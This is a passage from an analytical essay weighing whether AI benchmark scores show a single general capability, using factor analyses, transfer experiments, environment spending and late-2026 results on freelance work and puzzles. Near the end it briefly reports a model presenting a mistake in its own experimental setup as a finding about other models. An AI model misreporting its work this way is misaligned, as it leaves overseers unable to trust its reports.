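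Much of this reflects the passage of time, since later models are better at nearly everything. Release date alone accounted for between 47 percent (on GSM8K) and 72 percent (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. All the correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77 percent of the variance. A model that scored above the trend in mathematics usually did so in programming too. Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size, so the 77 percent may partly reflect size.

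#### Reasoning and execution

Besides the general component, Krakauer found a reasoning cluster, made up of competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and an execution cluster, made up of school arithmetic and programming. After he removed the time trend, scores still correlated at 0.86 within the reasoning cluster and 0.90 within the execution cluster, but at only 0.47 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science.

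Krakauer goes further and argues that improvement in one area comes at the expense of another, but the negative correlations he found are not evidence for this. When he subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, including −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science. The subtraction itself makes correlations negative. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in the first component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The five remainders then have to add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

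The clusters are uncertain because there are so few models. Krakauer checked his components with parallel analysis, which shuffles the scores on each benchmark among the models thousands of times and keeps a component only if it is larger than nearly all of its counterparts in the shuffled data. The first component easily passed, and the second did not. But the test could not have confirmed a second component even if one existed, because the first accounted for 90 percent of the variance, which left at most 10 percent for the second, and the second needed almost 30 percent to pass.

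#### From 92 to 64 percent

To follow changes over time, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
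| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to every company following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and the decline to companies beginning to specialise, for instance by training models to code or to reason at length before answering. On this view, AI has been moving away from a single general factor since early 2024, which would count against premise 4.

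The last figure cannot support this conclusion because it comes from only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60 percent of the variance on average, since four models can differ in at most three independent ways. The 64 percent result is hardly distinguishable from that. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not apply parallel analysis to this period and calls its apparent second factor a descriptive observation.

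The evidence for the earlier decline is slightly stronger. With all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 percent in the second period to 77 percent in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer argues that this must be real specialisation, because each period is too short for the time trend to matter much. But correlations also fall when models become more alike in general ability. Suppose that general ability contributes 9 units of variance to each score and skills specific to a benchmark contribute 1. The correlation between benchmarks is then 9/10, or 0.90, and the first component of five benchmarks accounts for 92 percent of the variance. If the standard deviation of general ability halves, its variance falls to 2.25. The correlation becomes 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, and the first component falls to 75 percent, even though no model has become more specialised.

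Saturation can also lower correlations, as happens when able people take an easy test. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, and Krakauer sets the threshold at 90 percent. Average performance on the five benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, so the later models had less room to differ. Saturation may also explain why HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a correlation of only 0.04. The early models were not tested on MMLU-Pro, and by the time it appeared, the best models had little left to gain on HumanEval. Krakauer instead takes the low correlation as a sign that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent.

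He also reports that the make-up of the general component changed. When he added the model DeepSeek V3 to the sample, the component's weights rotated by 6.4 degrees, by far the largest such change. It was still a small change, since the new weights had a similarity of 0.99 to the old ones, where 1 means identical. When all the models up to a given date are analysed together on the four benchmarks, the first component always explains at least 90 percent of the variance. Specialisation may well have increased since 2024, but these data can't distinguish its effects from those of a narrower range of ability and saturated benchmarks.

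### Comparing the percentages with human g

The first half of premise 4 is true of language models in the statistical sense. Their scores on different benchmarks mostly correlate positively, and a general factor summarises a large share of the differences between them. The shares look much higher than the 40 to 50 percent that is usual for human tests, but they measure different things:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share | What the share describes |
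|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | General factor, as part of all the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | Largest of five factors, as part of what the five explain |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | Single factor, as part of all the variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | First principal component |
| Krakauer, without the time trend | 19 | 5 | 77% | First principal component |

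The first principal component overstates the general factor most when there are few tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.475, which is typical for people, the component accounts for 58 percent of the variance with five tests and 49 percent with 40.

AI benchmarks also measure more precisely than human tests. The median reliability of Ilić and Gignac's tests was 0.97, partly because a language model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of the subtests in a standard adult IQ battery at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for measurement error with Spearman's formula raises the average human correlation from 0.475 to about 0.61 and the average for language models from 0.73 to 0.75, so measurement error accounts for nearly half of the original difference.

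Similarity between the tests accounts for some of the rest. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were parts of MMLU, and three of those used questions from the same section on elementary mathematics. The three tests of specialised knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with each other, about what one would expect if the models had taken the same test twice. Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal parts of IQ tests, which are also fairly alike, have average correlations of only 0.55 to 0.60. But those parts differ from one another more than two history exams do.

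Samples of AI models can contain many near copies, which human samples rarely do. Developers often take an existing model, train it slightly further and publish the result under a new name. Suppose a sample contains 50 variants of a weak model that scores about 30 percent on two benchmarks, and 50 variants of a strong model that scores about 70 percent on both. If each variant differs from its original by around 5 points in random directions, the correlation across all 100 is 0.94, but it reflects the difference between just two original models. Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by removing models with similar names and the same number of parameters, though two models with quite different names can still share an ancestor. Kearns kept nearly every model on the leaderboard, so that sample of 4,395 provides weaker evidence than its size suggests.

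Missing scores also distort the correlations between benchmarks. The correlation between two old benchmarks is calculated mostly from old models, and the correlation between two new ones from new models, so a single table can combine several populations of models. Restricting the analysis to models with complete scores avoids this but leaves few models, as Krakauer found. Companies also choose which models to release and which scores to publish, and they may train a model with particular benchmarks in mind, whereas people are not designed to do well on IQ tests.

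The biggest difference between human and AI studies is the range of ability. If psychologists gave the same tests to toddlers, schoolchildren and adults and analysed the scores together, they would find an enormous general factor, because the older groups would do better on everything. They avoid this by comparing people of the same age. Most AI studies mix models that differ by years in release date and by a factor of 100 or more in size. Epoch AI cites a benchmark with results for models ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

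The closest equivalents to comparing people of the same age are Krakauer's 77 percent, which is adjusted for release date, and Kearns's average correlation of 0.48, which is adjusted for model size. Kearns's figure is about the same as the average correlation between human tests. Neither study adjusted for both date and size, and models would still differ in training data and algorithms after both adjustments.

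## Why AI systems that do better on one benchmark do better on others

Premise 4 requires the general factor in AI scores to reflect a capacity, meaning something in a model that helps with many tasks and that training can increase. A general factor can exist without such a capacity, as in the imagined population whose separate mental modules all depended on childhood health.

### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

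Scott Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* that intelligence deserves a name as much as physical strength does. Calling the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than Alexander's grandmother amounts to predicting that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and a grip test. One word can cover all these predictions because whoever wins one of these contests nearly always wins the others. The word works less well for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other lift more. He notes that the grip strengths of people's two hands correlate at 0.76, barely more than verbal and mathematical SAT scores do.

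Alexander's evidence from machines is the history of AI. Researchers spent decades building knowledge of grammar or vision into programs by hand, and then large neural networks trained on a lot of data did better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this the bitter lesson. GPT-4 beats GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT, and Alexander expects larger networks with more data to keep improving at many things at once. He doesn't expect them to surpass people in every way.

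Alexander's account of strength shows that a correlation between abilities reveals little about its cause. Age and hormones affect all of a person's muscles, but he also mentions athletes and bodybuilders, who try to strengthen every muscle. Arm and leg strength would correlate among people at a gym even if no exercise improved both. Intelligence can therefore be a useful concept for AI without being a single capacity.

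One objection to applying g to AI systems is that the concept works for people because they share an architecture. Nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory and language, so someone who scores well on a written test usually has the other abilities a job requires. An AI system can lack one of these components entirely. In 2023 GPT-4 could do well on a bar exam, but it didn't have the long-term memory needed to represent a client over several meetings. For the same reason, it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car is more intelligent.

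Human g reflects only differences between people, so the brain architecture they share can't be its source, though it does make their test scores more informative. A better candidate is something that is the same throughout one brain but varies between brains, such as the properties of its neurons. The counterpart in AI might be the amount of computation used in training, since a larger network that trains for longer can improve at every subject in its data, much as better neurons might help with every kind of thinking.

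### Computation as the counterpart of g

If computation were the AI counterpart of g, the general factor should shrink once researchers control for how much computation each model used. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar test using release date instead of computation. The study collected scores on 12 benchmarks for 421 configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately, and focused on the 96 with complete scores. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the variance in that factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6 percent, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no real fall.

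Zhu knew the training compute of only 58 models. Among these, removing the effect of date lowered the share by 16.5 percentage points, but removing the effects of both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. If compute drives the factor, we would expect removing both to lower the share more. Zhu attributes the result to overlap between the two measures, since later models are also larger. With only 58 models, the difference could also be due to chance. The share is also an imperfect guide, because it would stay the same if the adjustment shrank all three factors equally.

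Effective compute would probably correlate more closely with the general factor than raw compute does, since it also accounts for better algorithms. But researchers measure how much better an algorithm is by how much less computation it needs to reach a given performance. Effective compute is therefore partly defined by performance, so calling it the cause of high scores is partly circular.

Computation also makes a model better only at what it trains on. AlphaGo used a great deal of computation and could play only Go. More computation can raise scores on many benchmarks together only if the training covers many subjects or learning one subject helps with others.

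### The deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is about which of these is happening. It starts with a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had several reasoning settings, the analysis used its best result. It filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models, which may exaggerate how alike related models are.

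The first component captured about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive. The largest was 0.30, for graduate-level science questions, while the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, had a weight of 0.19. The second component was only about as large as random data might produce. Its weights were positive for office work (0.42), two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and a factory-building game (0.33), and negative for understanding videos (−0.35), another test of vision (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26).

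The five models with the highest scores on the second component were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. A colleague of the essay's author recognised the pattern as "Claude", but the component could equally be named after what OpenAI's models are good at.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which one component would dominate. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything. AI has sometimes looked contingent, as with AlphaGo, and sometimes deep, as when models trained only to predict text began to beat specialised language programs.

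Benchmark scores look much the same whether AI systems have one general ability (the deep world) or several unrelated abilities that developers improve together (the contingent world). Suppose that three companies spend $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion on training. In the deep world, the money raises one ability, and the three models score 30, 60 and 90 on tests of mathematics, coding and law. In the contingent world, each company divides its money equally among separate training programmes for the three subjects, and the models get the same scores. In both worlds, all the correlations between tests are 1 and a single factor accounts for all the variance. The scores differ only if the richest company leaves out the law training, in which case its model would still score close to 90 on law in the deep world but close to zero in the contingent one.

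Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. But even Spearman's model gave each test a factor specific to that test, so a small second component is compatible with a mostly deep world.

Zhu got a similarly mild result when predicting scores on four benchmarks of professional or agentic work that were left out of the analysis. A model's average on the other benchmarks accounted for 77 percent of the variance, and three separate factors accounted for 81 percent. The three factors had no advantage when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted less well overall.

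To separate the two worlds, someone has to change what a model trains on, or test it on something its training didn't cover.

### Training on mathematics and testing on other tasks

A language model first learns to predict text on almost every subject. Developers then train it on particular skills, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Researchers can use only mathematics problems in this second stage and see whether scores on other benchmarks rise.

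In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Its average on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7 to 53.8 percent. Its scores also rose from 29.7 to 40.6 percent on a coding test and from 42.6 to 57.7 percent on graduate-level science, although the training included neither. Its score for following instructions barely changed, from 69.2 to 70.0 percent. In a copy trained instead to imitate written solutions to the same problems, that score fell to 42.3 percent. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 published models.

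These results look like the deep world, but the largest gain, from 10.7 to 65.4 percent on the planning test ACPBench, is misleading. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same starting model scored 54.3 percent before training on mathematics and 66.1 percent afterwards. The two studies' scores after training nearly agree, so most of the 55-point jump probably came from how the first study tested the starting model, which may not have given its answers in the expected form.

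The error matters because Huan and colleagues summarise transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other reasoning tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. They report a ratio of 79.6 percent, which would be about 15 percent without ACPBench.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to a second model, Gemma-3-12B. These are some of the changes in percentage points:

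| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −6.6 | −1.2 |

If a general capacity had grown, all the scores in a column should have moved in the same direction. Gemma is a weak test of this because its mathematics hardly improved. Qwen's mathematics improved a great deal, but it became worse at using tools and following instructions.

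Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixture to changes in how often a model uses each strategy. They compared 16 of Qwen's answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, though about 13 percent of the later answers used a strategy that did not appear in the earlier 16.

In their mathematical account, training carried to its limit keeps only the strategies that the training problems favour most, in the same proportions to one another as before. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and the mathematics problems it trains on favour A and B equally. After training, it uses A 62.5 percent of the time, B 37.5 percent and C never. If it carries out every strategy perfectly, its success on a new task that requires B rises from 30 to 37.5 percent, while its success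 on one that requires C falls from 20 percent to zero. Tasks improve together when they require the same strategies, which is closer to Thomson's overlapping elements than to a single capacity.

Allowing many attempts shows whether a model can now solve problems that were previously beyond it. After training on mathematics, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 16 to 33 percent. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 27 before training and 25 afterwards. On BoxNet puzzles, which it had rarely solved before, the share it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. Training on mathematics can therefore extend what a model can do elsewhere, but not reliably.

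#### Which subjects help each other

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 published models with the earlier versions they were trained from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields each model was trained on and fell by an average of 3.2 points in other fields. Results varied widely between models. Eight got worse even in the fields they were trained on, and two of those eight improved in other fields, one by 8.4 points.

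In their own, cleaner experiment, they trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere. When they started with a different model, mathematics training produced gains of 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Mathematics and coding seem to have something in common that legal questions lack. Among the published models, those trained only on code improved by 9.5 points in coding and 15.4 points in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training raised its score on the 2024 competition from 33.1 to 46.2 percent. But the published models trained on mathematics, code or both hardly changed (−0.3 points) on questions that depend on knowledge, in fields such as law,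 finance and medicine.

Training a model in one field does not reliably improve its performance in others. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics brought only marginal gains in coding and science, and that larger models became worse at logic puzzles. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that two small models kept or slightly improved their coding and general reasoning scores. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a model on 5,000 problems from one of four fields and found that training in other fields disturbed performance in mathematics and science more than in logic and puzzles.

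These experiments change only the later stage of training, mostly in models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Their results are evidence against the idea that more training in one subject reliably improves performance in every subject. But in the earlier stage, while learning from text, models may already have developed a single general capacity that later training only directs.

#### Training a model to learn

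Training may carry over better to other tasks if it teaches a way of learning instead of a subject. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on mathematics textbooks. The model that learned to study the textbooks for itself gained 1.7 percentage points on a test of finding information and 2.3 points on a test of applying new knowledge. Models that received fixed passages from the textbooks scored below the original model on the first test and below a version without the textbooks on the second.

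*LatentGym* (2026) used four sets of games in which players can learn a hidden pattern that carries over from one game to the next. Models trained on three of the sets earned an average of 14 percent more reward in the fourth. In *CrossEnv* (2026), models trained on office-like workflows with up to 14 steps also improved on workflows with 24 to 28, although the smallest model later declined on the longer ones. But *State2State* (2026) reports limited transfer from human-written tasks in one text-based world to a second world with related rules.

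The choice of training tasks seems to explain some of these differences. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents did better in unseen fields when their training environments contained more information and required more complex planning. These studies come closest to testing whether agents can learn new work quickly, an ability that would be the strongest support for premise 5. The gains so far are modest, and most of the new tasks resemble the training tasks.

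### Unfamiliar programming languages

A test that lies outside the training data would also distinguish the two possibilities. Such a test is hard to design because, as Epoch AI points out, outsiders don't know what models saw in training. Tests also attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, so the famous examples may be unrepresentative.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five leading models on the same 80 problems in familiar programming languages and in ones that hardly anyone uses. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the unfamiliar languages, the highest score was 11.2 percent, for Befunge-98, whose programs run in several directions across a grid of symbols. If programming skill were one ability that applied to any language, the drop should have been much smaller. But part of the drop occurred because the unfamiliar languages are deliberately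 awkward, and a good human programmer would also find the same problem harder in Befunge than in Python.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) gives a more favourable picture three months later. Agents handled unfamiliar languages by metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce other programs, so they could do most of their thinking in a language they knew well. This is real flexibility, and a low score from a model working without such methods can underestimate its ability. But the method depends on a strong existing skill, so it may not help in a field where the agent has nothing similar to build on.

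### What developers pay for

Developers know more than outsiders about how well training carries over, and their purchases give some indication. If training on any difficult task also made a model good at office work, a company would have little reason to pay for practice at filing expense reports. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at firms that sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic grading. Mathematics and coding came first, but demand was growing for office work, such as updating customer records or making a pivot table in a spreadsheet. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities.

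A task usually cost $200 to $2,000, and a copy of a website cost about $20,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Actual spending seems to have been much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments, and expected three to five times as much in 2026.

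Computation costs far more. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in one quarter of 2026, though that includes more than training. Training on a task also uses computation, about $2,400 worth by an estimate that Barber and Denain cite. Training on the tasks that $1 billion could buy would therefore cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. That money pays for particular skills, as does the money spent on the tasks themselves, so higher spending on computation doesn't show that general computation matters more than task-specific data.

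Companies' purchases of varied tasks fit the contingent world better, but they don't rule out a large shared ability. A company might buy varied tasks because variety strengthens general skill, or because a few extra points on spreadsheet work are worth the price to its customers. A researcher also told Barber and Denain that good tasks should draw on shared skills, which would be pointless advice if learning one task didn't help with others.

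Epoch AI doubts that there is a limit in principle to how many tasks developers can add to training. AI could therefore improve on almost everything even in the contingent world, as long as investment continued. The effective FLOP gap would then only partly measure how far AI has left to go, because it includes computation but not the cost of collecting tasks and checking answers.

### Whether evaluation needs a general capacity

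Some researchers think there is no need to look for a capacity behind the scores. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) separate three assumptions that people make when they call a model intelligent: that it should do well across many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence (stability), and that success reflects a real underlying capacity (realism). They argue that evaluation needs only generality.

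They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first improves average performance across all three sports and succeeds. The second treats handball and badminton as the fixed set of sports that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But they assume this incompatibility, which they would have to show to rule out a shared athletic capacity. Their formal version of realism, by contrast, is too permissive, because the capacity can consist of any number of separate quantities, and with enough of them it could fit any set of scores.

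They have a stronger reply to people who insist that intelligence is real. Scores can correlate because the tasks overlap and the systems share a way of learning, so the correlations give no reason to assume a further capacity. The experiments with mathematics and code fit this reply well, because training carried over most between subjects that seem to share methods.

Dhar and colleagues also show that testing a model on n independent tasks reduces the error in its estimated average performance by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks give an estimate about ten times as precise as one task does. This holds if the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters. But benchmarks aren't a random sample of paid work, because researchers prefer tasks that are short and easy to grade.

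Dhar and colleagues are right that someone choosing between existing models can ignore the capacity, since a company that wants expense reports done can test each model on expense reports. Davidson's question is about tasks that no system can do yet, so there are no scores to average. In the deep world, rising scores on today's benchmarks would be good evidence that those tasks are coming within reach. In the contingent world, the same scores would mostly reflect which tasks developers had already trained their models to do.

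## Whether AI competence has spread across tasks together

By late 2026, AI systems could do a sizeable share of some kinds of paid work. If the effective FLOP gap is narrow, a system that can do 20 percent of some kind of work should need little further improvement to do nearly all of it. In the bell-curve model of task difficulty, a tenfold increase in effective compute takes a system from 20 percent of tasks to 88 percent if the whole gap is 1.6 orders of magnitude, but to only 48 percent if the gap is 4 orders and 37 percent if it is 6.3.

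The pattern of failures also depends on whether the gap is narrow or wide. If it is narrow, and the remaining tasks all require slightly more ability than systems now have, weak spots should disappear at about the same time, including those that no developer has worked on. If the gap is wide, a system can surpass people at some tasks while failing at others that people find no harder. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness.

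AI can cross even a wide gap in a few years if effective compute grows fast enough, so fast progress alone isn't evidence that the gap is narrow.

### Freelance projects and unfamiliar puzzles

The clearest evidence of broad gains comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers for, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and product design. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on six projects, or 2.5 percent.

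The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a model released in November 2026, gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, or 99 of 240 projects. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had 43. With that many projects, chance could explain a difference of a few percentage points, but not one of 23 points.

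A better setup accounts for some of the increase. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

The bell-curve model can turn these gains into a rough estimate of the compute gap. Going from 2.5 to 41.3 percent of freelance projects takes 1.74σ of extra ability, where σ is the standard deviation of project difficulty. If effective compute grew tenfold over that year and caused the whole gain, σ is about 0.57 orders of magnitude, and going from 20 to 99 percent takes 1.8 orders, which is a narrow gap. If half of the gain came from better tools, bigger budgets and practice on similar projects, the estimate doubles to 3.6 orders. Developers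 don't publish the information needed to choose between these figures. The estimate also covers only freelance projects, and Davidson expected paid work as a whole to be more varied than any benchmark.

Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the same setup by then. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

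The rise from 1 to 79 percent took eight months. It is a gain of 3.1σ, almost as large as the gain from doing 20 percent of tasks to doing 99 percent. Similarly, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty within six months.

These results show that plateaus exist, at least within a set of similar tasks. All the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles require the same kind of exploration, so a system that can solve some of them is close to solving most of them. Davidson's estimate for Go supported the same conclusion.

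The most promising argument for premise 5 was that a system able to learn any new task efficiently would find most jobs about equally hard. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles test that kind of learning more directly than most benchmarks do. If AI systems had mainly lacked this ability, success on the puzzles should have brought most other work within reach. Yet Fable 5.2 still failed 59 percent of the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the puzzles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but failed 79 percent of the projects. Skill at learning the rules of a small game may not carry over to learning a profession, which can take months and involves goals that nobody has written down.

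### Different strengths at the same general level

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems would occupy research mathematicians. Few people would expect someone with that ability to fail four out of five freelance projects. The comparison is a little unfair because no one person could do all the projects either, and an architect, for example, might be unable to animate an advertisement. But GPT-6 Astra's failures are not limited to a few professions it never learned.

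Anthropic's table allows a comparison of several models on the same tests. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9 | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6 | 64.9 | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4 | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
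| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8 | 73.4 | 64.4 | 71.0 |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6 | 74.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5 | 66.1 | 61.2 | 52.0 |
| Academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 65.6 | 74.2 | 67.7 | 57.2 |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 |

If one ability determined the scores on every test, the models would rank in the same order on all of them. Fable 5.2 comes first in every row, but the order of the others varies. GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 by 26 points at reading charts but trails it by 9.5 points at knowledge work.

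Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 also varies by task, at 2 points for computer use and 20 points for freelance projects. Mowshowitz's impression from using both models was that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better for most purposes, but he recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. A single ability could produce these uneven gaps, because two systems of different ability will both succeed at easy tasks and differ only on hard ones, but it could not produce the changes in rank.

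Some of these relative weaknesses persist from one version to the next. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points ahead of Fable 5.1. On versions of the index limited to one field, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) still judged it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

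Jaggedness of this size may not last long. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on the same index, so the leading score rose by about 16 points in roughly a year. If the separate scales are comparable, the 6 points between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and its software engineering equal four or five months of progress at that rate. Differences between freelance projects seem to be much larger.

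### Epoch AI's own work

An organisation can avoid some of the problems with public benchmarks by testing models on its own work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100 percent would mean it could safely leave the task to AI.

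In the October 2026 round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, at 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still considers this a failure, because all the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so they returned nothing in 22 percent of runs. It reported this as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup.

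Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

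The 17-point difference is evidence against treating the index as a measure of readiness for any kind of work. An employer comparing the two models by index score would have expected them to do about equally well. With only about ten tasks, however, a few unusual results could account for much of the difference.

No model met the standard on any task, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI masters it, AI will always fail everything that remains. The number of tasks removed, so far only one, would be a better measure of progress.

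Partial scores are also a poor guide to how far away full automation is. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65 percent, the model meets all ten about 1 percent of the time. At 82 percent, this rises to 14 percent, at 95 percent to 60 percent, and at 99 percent to 90 percent. Many tasks could therefore become acceptable during the last few points of improvement, much as jobs became doable late in Davidson's example of 100 subtasks. This is the strongest argument for a narrow gap in these results. It weakens if the requirements models miss are the hardest ones, as Hong and colleagues suspect. They found that models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

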